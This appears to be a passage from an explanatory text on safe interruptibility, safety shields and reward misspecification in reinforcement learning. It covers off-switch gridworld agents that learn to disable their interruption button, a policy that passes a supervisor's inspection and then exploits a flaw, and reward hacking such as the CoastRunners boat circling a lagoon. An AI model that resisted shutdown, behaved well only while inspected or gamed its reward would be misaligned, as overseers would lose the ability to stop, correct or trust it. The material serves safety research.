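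In the two-state example, an interruption in state 2 gives Q-learning information about action B but leaves its estimate for A in that state at 2. Q-learning therefore values A in state 1 at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa averages over the actions the system actually takes. If half of the actions in state 2 are interruptions, Sarsa values that state at no more than 1.5 and A in state 1 at no more than 1.75, so it settles on B.

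Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The changed update draws a′ from the system's own policy instead of using the action the system executed.

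They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist shutdown, although it is uncomputable and so could not be built.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other. The system must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so θ has to rise gradually. If the operator always interrupted in a certain state, the system might never learn what its other actions there would do.

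One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. The robot ignores half the presses on the fourth visit, one in ten on the hundredth and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. Another sets θ to 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps.

Few of these conditions hold outside a simulator:

- Some states are impossible to leave. A robot that falls down a lift shaft can't return to the warehouse floor and try something else.
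- Unlimited exploration is what operators often interrupt a system to prevent.
- An emergency stop that sometimes does nothing is unacceptable, especially early in training, when the system behaves worst.
- Go and plasma control have too many states for a table. A neural network has to estimate the values instead, and an update meant for one action can shift its estimates for others.

The theorem also describes only the limit. It guarantees that the bias from interruptions disappears eventually, without saying how soon.

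This problem doesn't arise for a system that has stopped learning. Orseau and Armstrong point out that designers can train a policy without interruptions and add the ability to interrupt it afterwards. The plasma controller's designers, for example, froze its network before running it on the tokamak. The problem remains for systems that keep learning in use, as a pricing program might in a changing market.

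### The objective behind the algorithm

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the question to anything that comes between a policy and the action a machine carries out. It adds to a Markov decision process a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the machine executes action a when its policy is π and the state is s. The function can represent an operator's override, a blocked action or a worn-out motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects a policy before letting it run.

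A system might avoid such modifications by steering towards states where they are rarer, as the warehouse robot does by staying indoors. It might also change its policy to avoid triggering them. If a manager replaces every price above €10, for example, a pricing program might learn to charge €9.99. Langlois and Everitt show that what a system learns depends on which of three objectives its training method optimizes. These objectives have the same solutions in an ordinary Markov decision process, but different ones once something modifies the actions.

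The most direct objective is to maximise the reward actually collected. Evolution strategies do this by randomly varying a policy and favouring the variants that score well. Q-learning solves an equation for the best possible values, and that equation doesn't contain the modification function. Sarsa's objective is to estimate the value of the current policy and improve on it. That objective becomes ambiguous when actions are modified, because "the current policy" could mean the one the system has learned (Virtual Sarsa) or the one the machine carries out (Empirical Sarsa).

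| Algorithm | Steers away from modifications? | Adjusts its policy so as not to trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

An operator can't predict how an algorithm will respond to interruption just from knowing that it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications, as Q-learning does, and the other two behave differently from each other. These results conflict with earlier work, which had attributed the difference in responses to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy.

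Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a tiny environment with a flawed reward function. The system chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and one time in ten it gets the other option. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either case. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system loses 3 points.

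Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The task was repeatedly aborted, and they averaged about −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging about 0.6. The evolution strategy did the task properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task, averaging about 2.7. A policy that never exploited the flaw would have averaged 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

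The evolution strategy's policy passes inspection and then misbehaves. Langlois and Everitt compare this to the "treacherous turn" that writers on superintelligence fear, but the behavior arose in an environment with three states, from a method that only compares total scores. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see the flaw from their failures.

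### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments made of square cells, includes the best-known test of interruptibility. A robot has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables this interruption.

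Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, who ran language models in the same grid, gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps and of the route via the button as 12. The possible returns are therefore:

| Route | If not frozen | If frozen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | about −100 | about −29 |
| Via the button | 38 | cannot happen | 38 |

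Disabling the switch takes four extra steps but raises the average return by about 67 points, so a system that maximises reward will disable it. Leike and colleagues want the robot to take the direct route anyway, because it should neither seek nor avoid interruption. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to shutdown resistance impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. In this grid, the loss averages about 67 points per episode.

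Whether Q-learning learns to press the button depends on how the programmer implements the interruption. If the robot chooses "left" and the environment holds it in place, "left" leads nowhere in the training data, so Q-learning lowers the value of "left" and learns to press the button. If the interruption instead replaces "left" with "up", which pushes the robot against a wall, the robot stays in the same cell as in the first case, but the bad result counts against "up" and the direct route keeps its high value. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible only with the second implementation.

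Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning algorithms on the grid. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not. But they had to modify their Rainbow code so that it learned from the action the robot executed ("up") instead of the one it had proposed ("left"). They also turned off a standard feature that adds up several steps of actual rewards before relying on an estimate, because it makes Rainbow partly on-policy. An engineer could undo the protection with a routine code change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises that, in systems with shields, the part that estimates values should learn from the executed action, not only from the blocked proposal.

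Langlois and Everitt's results on a slightly modified version of this grid matched their theory. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa went back and forth between the two behaviors, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The theory calls for a shrinking rate, but that had been too slow to be practical.

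An operator could also put the off switch out of the system's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside an agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. This would be enough in the gridworld, because a robot with no button to press can only take the corridor or wander until time runs out, for a reward of −100. But it would not solve the problem in the warehouse, where the robot avoids interruption by staying indoors and never touches the switch.

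### Newer methods and several learners

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Examples include policy-gradient methods such as A2C, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. According to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), when a supervisor overrides such a policy outright, the overridden steps contribute nothing to its update, so it can remain unreliable in the states where the supervisor steps in most. A common remedy is to train the policy to imitate the supervisor on those steps.

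A policy can still learn to avoid interruption even if training leaves out the overridden steps. The steps before an override still count, and if the override reduces the rewards that follow, policy-gradient training makes those earlier steps less likely. A robot trained this way could learn to stay indoors.

When several systems learn together, each can also learn from the others' interruptions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) found conditions that ensure their version of safe interruptibility for systems that learn about joint actions. These conditions are not sufficient for systems that learn independently. An independent learner treats the other systems as part of its environment, so interrupting one of them seems to change that environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by letting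 every system detect interruptions and discard the affected observations. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting data can cause bias, but El Mhamdi and colleagues show that a suitable deletion can satisfy their definition of safe interruptibility.

### Learning from being stopped

A safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to carry it back each time. That is acceptable if the reward function is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. But if people stop the robot because the designers forgot about water damage, it learns nothing from being stopped. A Q-learning robot leaves the switch alone because it treats the interruption as irrelevant to its task, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which defers because the human's decision is informative.

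The algorithms that ignored the off switch also failed to avoid damage. In another gridworld, they drank whisky that made most of their later moves random. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can prevent this when they control how the system records each kind of event. If the data record damage as an effect of the environment and interruption as a change of action, Q-learning will avoid damage but still ignore interruption.

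Planned interruptions are harder to handle. If the warehouse closes at 2 a.m., the owner wants the robot to put down its box beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Some engineers instead deliberately train systems to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show when this goes wrong in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. In their set-up, the system learns from a stop that something was unacceptable, but not what to do instead. Only the best policy avoids being stopped if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but many policies, including useless ones, avoid it if the supervisor stops only the worst actions.

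Researchers trained a simulated spacecraft with a supervisor that stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. Under an existing method that trains a system only to avoid being stopped, the craft stayed away from the ground altogether. The researchers' own method also penalises departures from an earlier, partly competent policy, and under it the craft learned to land. The supervisor was a program, so the experiment doesn't show how training would work with people, who intervene less regularly. It does show that a drop in interventions is weak evidence that a system is getting better at its task.

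### Handing control back

Even a system that has stopped learning, and so can't learn to avoid interruption, may perform badly once the operator returns control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated drone that crosses a 20-metre square among ten other aircraft. The drone receives its destination only intermittently, so its neural network must keep a memory of the flight. During an override, the network keeps updating that memory while a supervisor steers the drone along a path the network didn't choose.

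Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In about 15% of pairs flown with a standard network, the drone collided after regaining control from the override but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. The network's memory was part of the cause. When the researchers copied the memory from an overridden flight into the matching uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because it also erased useful information.

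A single long override caused more failures than several short ones. In flights that its twin completed, the drone failed about 30% of the time with four half-second overrides and 48% of the time with one two-second override.

The researchers then redesigned the network so that its inputs included its last proposal and whether a supervisor had replaced that proposal. The best design reduced collisions after an override by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. They also tested each design in 40 flights in which a person took over once per flight. The standard network failed in about 65% of cases where its twin succeeded, while the redesigned networks failed in 21% to 25%. Only one person took part, and the drones flew in a simplified two-dimensional world, but the operator was trying to prevent collisions or steer the drone towards its destination.

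## What does limiting a system's actions guarantee?

Before a system runs, designers can also restrict what it can do, whatever its objective and however it learns. The simplest restriction is a small, fixed set of actions, such as the legal moves in Go. This restriction needs no monitoring, but it comes from the program's interface rather than its task, so a general agent that plays chess through a computer's command line can do much more than move pieces.

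Masking removes the actions that a rule forbids in the current state. Langlois and Everitt express a mask as a formula that sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If a policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions and a mask removes the first, the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

A mask blocks only the actions on its list of forbidden actions, but an action that is harmless in itself can make later harm unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A shield therefore checks each action against a model of what could happen next. Whether any such check can enforce a given rule depends on which events the designers can prevent.

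### Which rules can a supervisor enforce?

In the early 1980s, the control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out exactly which rules are enforceable. Their supervisory control theory describes a machine as a set of states, with events that move it from one state to another. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only those that Ramadge and Wonham called controllable. It can't force any event to happen.

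The textbook example of Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Hands-On Python Software Tool*, is an office printer:

| State | Event | Next state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start | Working | Yes |
| Working | Finish | Idle | No |
| Working | Manual stop | Idle | Yes |
| Working | Breakdown | Broken | No |
| Broken | Repair | Idle | Yes |

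Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the machine can produce, starting from idle. Let K be the set of sequences that the rule permits, including the beginnings of those sequences, and let Σᵤ be the set of events that the supervisor can't disable. A supervisor can make the machine do everything in K and nothing else if and only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

The left-hand side contains every sequence that the machine can produce and that consists of a permitted sequence followed by one event the supervisor can't disable. The formula requires the rule to permit all of these sequences. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) describes this as making it impossible for the machine to be "pushed" outside the rule.

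A supervisor can enforce the rule that nobody stops a job halfway, because the only event it forbids is the manual stop, which the supervisor can disable. Now suppose the rule is that the printer never breaks down. This rule permits the sequence "start" but forbids "start, breakdown", which the printer can produce because the supervisor can't disable the breakdown. The formula therefore fails, and no supervisor can enforce the rule while letting the printer work.

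The proof is short. If the formula holds, the supervisor can keep the system within K by disabling every controllable event that would lead out of K, because the events it can't disable never lead out. If the formula fails, some permitted sequence can continue with an event that leads out of K and that the supervisor can't disable.

When a rule fails the test, a supervisor can still enforce part of it. Cai's second example is a warehouse robot that must stay out of an area where people work. Traffic lights control some of its routes but not others. One shelf area has an uncontrolled route into the people's area, so the supervisor has to keep the robot away from those shelves by turning an earlier light red. In a larger warehouse, closing off the shelves creates a dead end that the robot can enter by another uncontrolled route, so the supervisor has to close the whole upper route at the robot's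 starting point. Applied to the printer, the same procedure prevents breakdowns by never letting the machine start.

Disabling everything would often satisfy a rule trivially. Ramadge and Wonham therefore asked for the supervisor that disables as little as possible, and they proved that every rule has a single largest enforceable part. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field by Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), explains that an algorithm can find the best supervisor for a given model in reasonable time, but the model grows very quickly as components are added. Ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states.

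The supervisor must also observe enough of the system to enforce a rule. Suppose a printer must not start with an empty ink cartridge. If the supervisor cannot tell how much ink is left, it has to treat full and empty cartridges alike. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the general condition that a rule must be "observable" as well as controllable when the supervisor sees only some events. Wonham and colleagues add that in this case there is, in general, no single least restrictive supervisor.

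"Controllable" describes a rule here. In the older and more common sense, which comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman, a system is controllable if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other in finite time.

### Shields for learning systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to systems that learn. One example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner controls the valve and tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

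The designers first turn the safety rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads events as they happen and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. For the valve, it has to track how many seconds have passed since the setting last changed. A second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, describes how the water can behave. For example, if the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the next level can be anywhere from 50 to 52 litres. The abstraction leaves out energy use because it doesn't affect safety.

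Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any water level the abstraction allows, and the system then picks a valve setting. The system loses if play ever reaches the error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, even though the real environment isn't one.

An algorithm then works backwards from the error state. It discards that state, then discards every state from which the environment could force the play into a discarded one, repeating this second step until none are left to discard. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the play in that region.

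The shield prevents the tank's valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and fill a tank that already held 94. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3, the tank could drain before the valve was allowed to open again.

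The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. Before the choice, it works as a mask, giving the learner a list of safe actions. After the choice, it replaces the learner's action if that action is unsafe. The learner may also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. How a learner adapts to replaced actions depends on its algorithm, as the off-switch gridworld showed. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay on after training because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

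They prove that their shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

In experiments on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. Performance also depended on how the shield and the learner interacted. In the larger grid world, only a learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty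 for corrections found the best path.

### Shields that allow some risk

In many environments, no useful action is perfectly safe. The kind of shield just described blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable risk of harm, however small. An operator might prefer to accept, say, a 5% chance of failure across the whole task.

A shield that tolerates no risk can keep every policy safe and leave unchanged every policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any accepted risk above 0 and below 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

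In their example, the accepted risk is 50%. The system enters one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a disastrous one. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the state the system has reached. If the system chooses the disastrous action there, the shield can't distinguish between the two policies, because they differ only in what the system would have done in the other state.

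Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every action carries a 1% risk of failure, a limit of 1% per action allows them all, and after 100 actions the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Heck and colleagues give a smaller example with two risky actions and an overall limit of 20%. Taking either action brings the total risk to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. A widely used type of probabilistic shield compares each action only with the safest one currently available, and it can allow both. In one of their tests, on power management, a shield of this type allowed every action the system proposed, and the system reached a bad state 47.9% of the time, although the strictest limit tested was 1%.

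Designers can avoid this by giving the shield a memory. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) spreads a fixed risk budget over the whole run. With a budget of 5% and 1,000 steps, each step may use 0.005%. If the learner's action would exceed that allowance, a backup policy trained purely for safety takes over. Heck and colleagues' shield starts by allowing only the safest choices and approves others one at a time, as long as the worst combination of approved choices stays within the overall limit.

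They tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit. Without a shield, a reward-seeking agent fell in 12.5% of the time.

| Accepted risk | Choices allowed by a zero-tolerance shield | Choices allowed by the gradual shield | Risk under the gradual shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 12.5% |

The agent in the last row was within the limit without the shield, but the shield still blocked 6.4% of its choices. The impossibility theorem shows that some interference of this kind is unavoidable. The prototype made 700 to 3,000 checks per second, including simulation time. That is fast enough for many tasks, but the plasma controller on TCV issues 10,000 commands per second.

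### Where the model comes from

All these guarantees assume a correct model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Such a model can be easy to get if the environment is a program. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a grid world, and the user doesn't have to write or even inspect it. This method doesn't work for a market or a hospital, because neither is a program.

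Designers can estimate a model from data, but this weakens the guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield is safe from the first step of training if the transition probabilities are known. If the system estimates them from experience, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the only guarantee is that its estimates eventually converge, which is little help early in training.

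*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tests how shields perform when the estimates are poor. It compares shields that treat the best estimate of each probability as the truth with "robust" shields that allow for every value in a confidence interval. In a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, the first kind often broke the safety limit when there were few or moderately many samples, though its rewards were often high. The robust shields stayed within the limit. They earned less reward when data were scarce, but approached the results of a shield with a perfect model as the data grew. With very few samples in a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

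The tests used only 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds, too few to measure a small risk accurately. The proof is stronger evidence, and it holds whenever the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

Events that have never happened are particularly difficult to rule out. If an event does not occur in 100 trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is still about 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without the event, the upper end is about 0.04%, but it never reaches zero. To rule the event out, the designers have to know beforehand which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

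### Physical systems

Engineers use related methods for machines that move continuously, where there are no separate states to list. A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly the filter lets it approach.

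For a cart rolling towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. The condition limits the cart's speed to α times that distance. If α is 0.5 per second, the cart may travel at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If the controller's command exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed. This simple version works only if the cart can change speed instantly. For a heavy vehicle, the designers have to include the braking distance in h. Finding a suitable formula for a complicated machine can be very difficult.

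Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control to the backup when the machine approaches a state from which the backup could no longer recover. Engineers don't have to verify the complex controller, but the backup must have somewhere safe to take the machine. A delivery robot's backup can usually stop the robot where it is, but an aircraft's backup must be able to fly the aircraft.

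### Is a bounded system still useful?

Restricting a system enough to make it safe sometimes leaves it unable to do anything worthwhile, as with the printer that must never break down. But in Go, allowing only legal moves doesn't weaken a system's play, because an illegal move can't help anyone win. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shields often helped the learner by sparing it a long series of failures.

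Heck and colleagues' results show that a shield can restrict one agent much more than another on the same task. In a large simulated drone delivery, a zero-tolerance shield allowed 98.7% of the choices of an agent trained to be cautious, but only 16.0% of the choices of an agent trained for reward alone. Without a shield, the cautious agent reached a bad state 1.6% of the time and the reward-only agent 91.2%. The rule and the environment were the same for both, so the difference comes from how strongly each agent's training conflicted with the rule. This is a reason to include safety in the objective even when a shield is in place.

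The share of choices a shield blocks is an imperfect measure of how much it reduces the system's usefulness. Blocking a choice does not matter if another is just as good, but blocking a single choice can make a task impossible. The worst cases occur when useful and harmful behaviour begin with the same action, because the shield must allow or block that action before anyone knows which will follow.

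### Where the guarantees end

A shield guarantees nothing if the environment departs from the shield's model of it. Suppose the water tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, 9 litres flow in over the next three seconds, and the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only where the model is right. In their game, the system wins automatically when the environment does something the model rules out, so their theorem still holds when the tank overflows. The shield could detect that the water is rising faster than the model allows and raise an alarm, but only after the valve has opened.

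A shield can't enforce every rule. It can enforce a safety rule in the technical sense, which is a rule whose violations are always complete by some definite moment. "The tank must not overflow" is one example. "Every complaint must eventually receive an answer" is not a safety rule, because the answer could still come tomorrow, however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline of five days would make it one. Rules such as "do not collude" or "do not mislead the customer" are much harder to replace with ones a shield can enforce. The same high price can result from collusion in one market and from expensive raw materials in another, so a list of forbidden prices would either miss some collusion or block some honest pricing.

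Harmless steps can also add up to harm when no chance is involved. A rule that limits price rises to 1% a day lets a price double in 70 days. An automaton can track how much has accumulated. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, for example, the robot may stand on a bomb for two steps in a row but no longer. Designers could similarly limit how far a price may rise in a year. But they have to know beforehand which total matters, and a shield that tracks the price won't detect a gradual fall in quality.

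The most important limitation of restricting a narrow system's actions is that a simple output can still have a large effect. On a full-sized Go board, AlphaZero chooses among at most 362 options, which are the 361 points and a pass. A program that picks one of 362 health articles to show a reader has the same number of options. A bad move in Go at worst loses a game, but a bad article might persuade someone to stop taking their medicine.

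In supervisory control, the reader's next action is an event that the program's supervisor can't disable. Suppose the rule is that no reader ever comes to harm by following an article. If any reader might misapply any article, the supervisor can enforce the rule only by showing nothing, just as the printer that must not break down can never start. As a sensible precaution, the designers can restrict the program to articles that doctors have approved. This guarantees that readers see only approved articles, but the effect still depends on the doctors' judgement and on what readers do.

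Limiting prices raises the same difficulty. The range Frick allowed included the monopoly price, and a cap just above the competitive price would have prevented most of the harm to customers. But whoever sets the cap has to know the competitive price, which changes with costs. If the cap is €5 and the cost of supplying the product rises to €6, the firm loses money on every sale until somebody raises the cap.

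A limit on a system's outputs works best when the output is itself what needs limiting. A purchasing program with a budget of €1,000 a day can't spend more than that, however poor its decisions are. The cap on coil current in Adishchev and colleagues' tokamak controller also held in every simulated run, but it didn't guarantee that the plasma would be well placed, because its position also depends on how the plasma responds.

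## What can an operator do when the objective is written wrongly?

A system can stay within every limit its operator sets and still pursue the wrong goal. If the objective as written isn't what the designers intended, the operator has to notice the error, stop the system and repair it.

### Two scores

Leike and colleagues, who designed the off-switch grid, deliberately built specification errors into several of their other gridworlds. Each of these has two scores. The robot sees the reward function and learns to maximise it, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want.

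In the boat race, the robot steers around a small track and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The performance function counts laps. Moving back and forth over one arrow tile earns 3 points every two moves, the same rate as sailing around the track, but completes no laps. The designers based this grid on a real case involving a program that was learning the video game *CoastRunners*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who worked on them, retells the case. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

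In the box-pushing task, a box stands between the robot and its goal. As in the off-switch grid, the reward function favours reaching the goal quickly. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall, but the reward function doesn't depend on where the box is.

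Leike and colleagues tested the same two learning algorithms as in the off-switch grid, A2C and Rainbow. In both tasks, both algorithms earned high rewards and performed poorly. More training doesn't solve this. A system with a correct reward function scores higher when it overcomes its own weaknesses, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. (Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal if the training environment is unrepresentative, which is a separate problem.)

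Outside a gridworld, nobody has the performance function written down. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three ways to get an objective wrong, using the example of a city that wants to shorten commutes and to cut carbon emissions by reducing acceleration. The objective might include both aims but give one too little weight. It might use a poor measure of the right idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it might measure speed on only part of the road network, such as the highways, in which case congestion may move to local streets.

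### What happens to the features an objective leaves out

Suppose a video site has 100 recommendation slots. It gives x of them to videos that bring in advertising revenue and y to videos that add variety. Each feature has diminishing returns, and the owner values both equally:

true value = √x + √y, where x + y = 100.

The written objective counts only revenue, √x. A program starts with 10 slots for revenue and gradually moves the others across.

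| Slots for revenue | Slots for variety | Written objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both scores rise until the slots are evenly divided. After that, the written objective keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually below its starting level.

This is a small version of a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), in which people value several features of the world that all draw on shared resources, but the written objective mentions only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a feature the objective mentions.

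That need not be harmful. If the site had to keep 20 slots for variety, the program would stop at 80 and 20, where the true value is 13.4, higher than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a loss is guaranteed if an omitted feature can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the second condition holds. In their own example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising any two of these eventually lowers the total.

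The theorem doesn't establish how soon the loss occurs, and a weak program might never get past the even split. The model also assumes that the system can trade every feature for the others. A Go program can't do this, because its moves affect only the board.

Even a small error in the written reward can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a written reward that is correct everywhere except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of what the goal gives. Once the system reaches the goal, it has to wait a long time before it can earn that reward again. If the goal is worth 100 points and each round takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns an average of 0.1 points per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 5 points per step, so the system never goes further.

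### How rarely a proxy is safe

Researchers often call the written objective a proxy for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward.

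Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher is never worth less to the owner.

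That changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. A second policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It has a lower proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher true reward, 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a system can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't change this result. If the system has a finite list of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but designers may not know what it is.

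Skalse and colleagues apply this result to narrow tasks. If a reward for one small task is a proxy for people's broader values, the theorem implies that it is hackable, so designers can't assume that a narrow reward won't conflict with those values. Go is an exception because every way of playing is equally good by those values, which isn't true of the ways to run the video site.

The definition is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, even though no dishwashing robot will discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, in which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy is the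 video site's starting division, hacking begins when revenue gets more than 90 slots, although the true value starts to fall after 50.

### More capable systems find more errors

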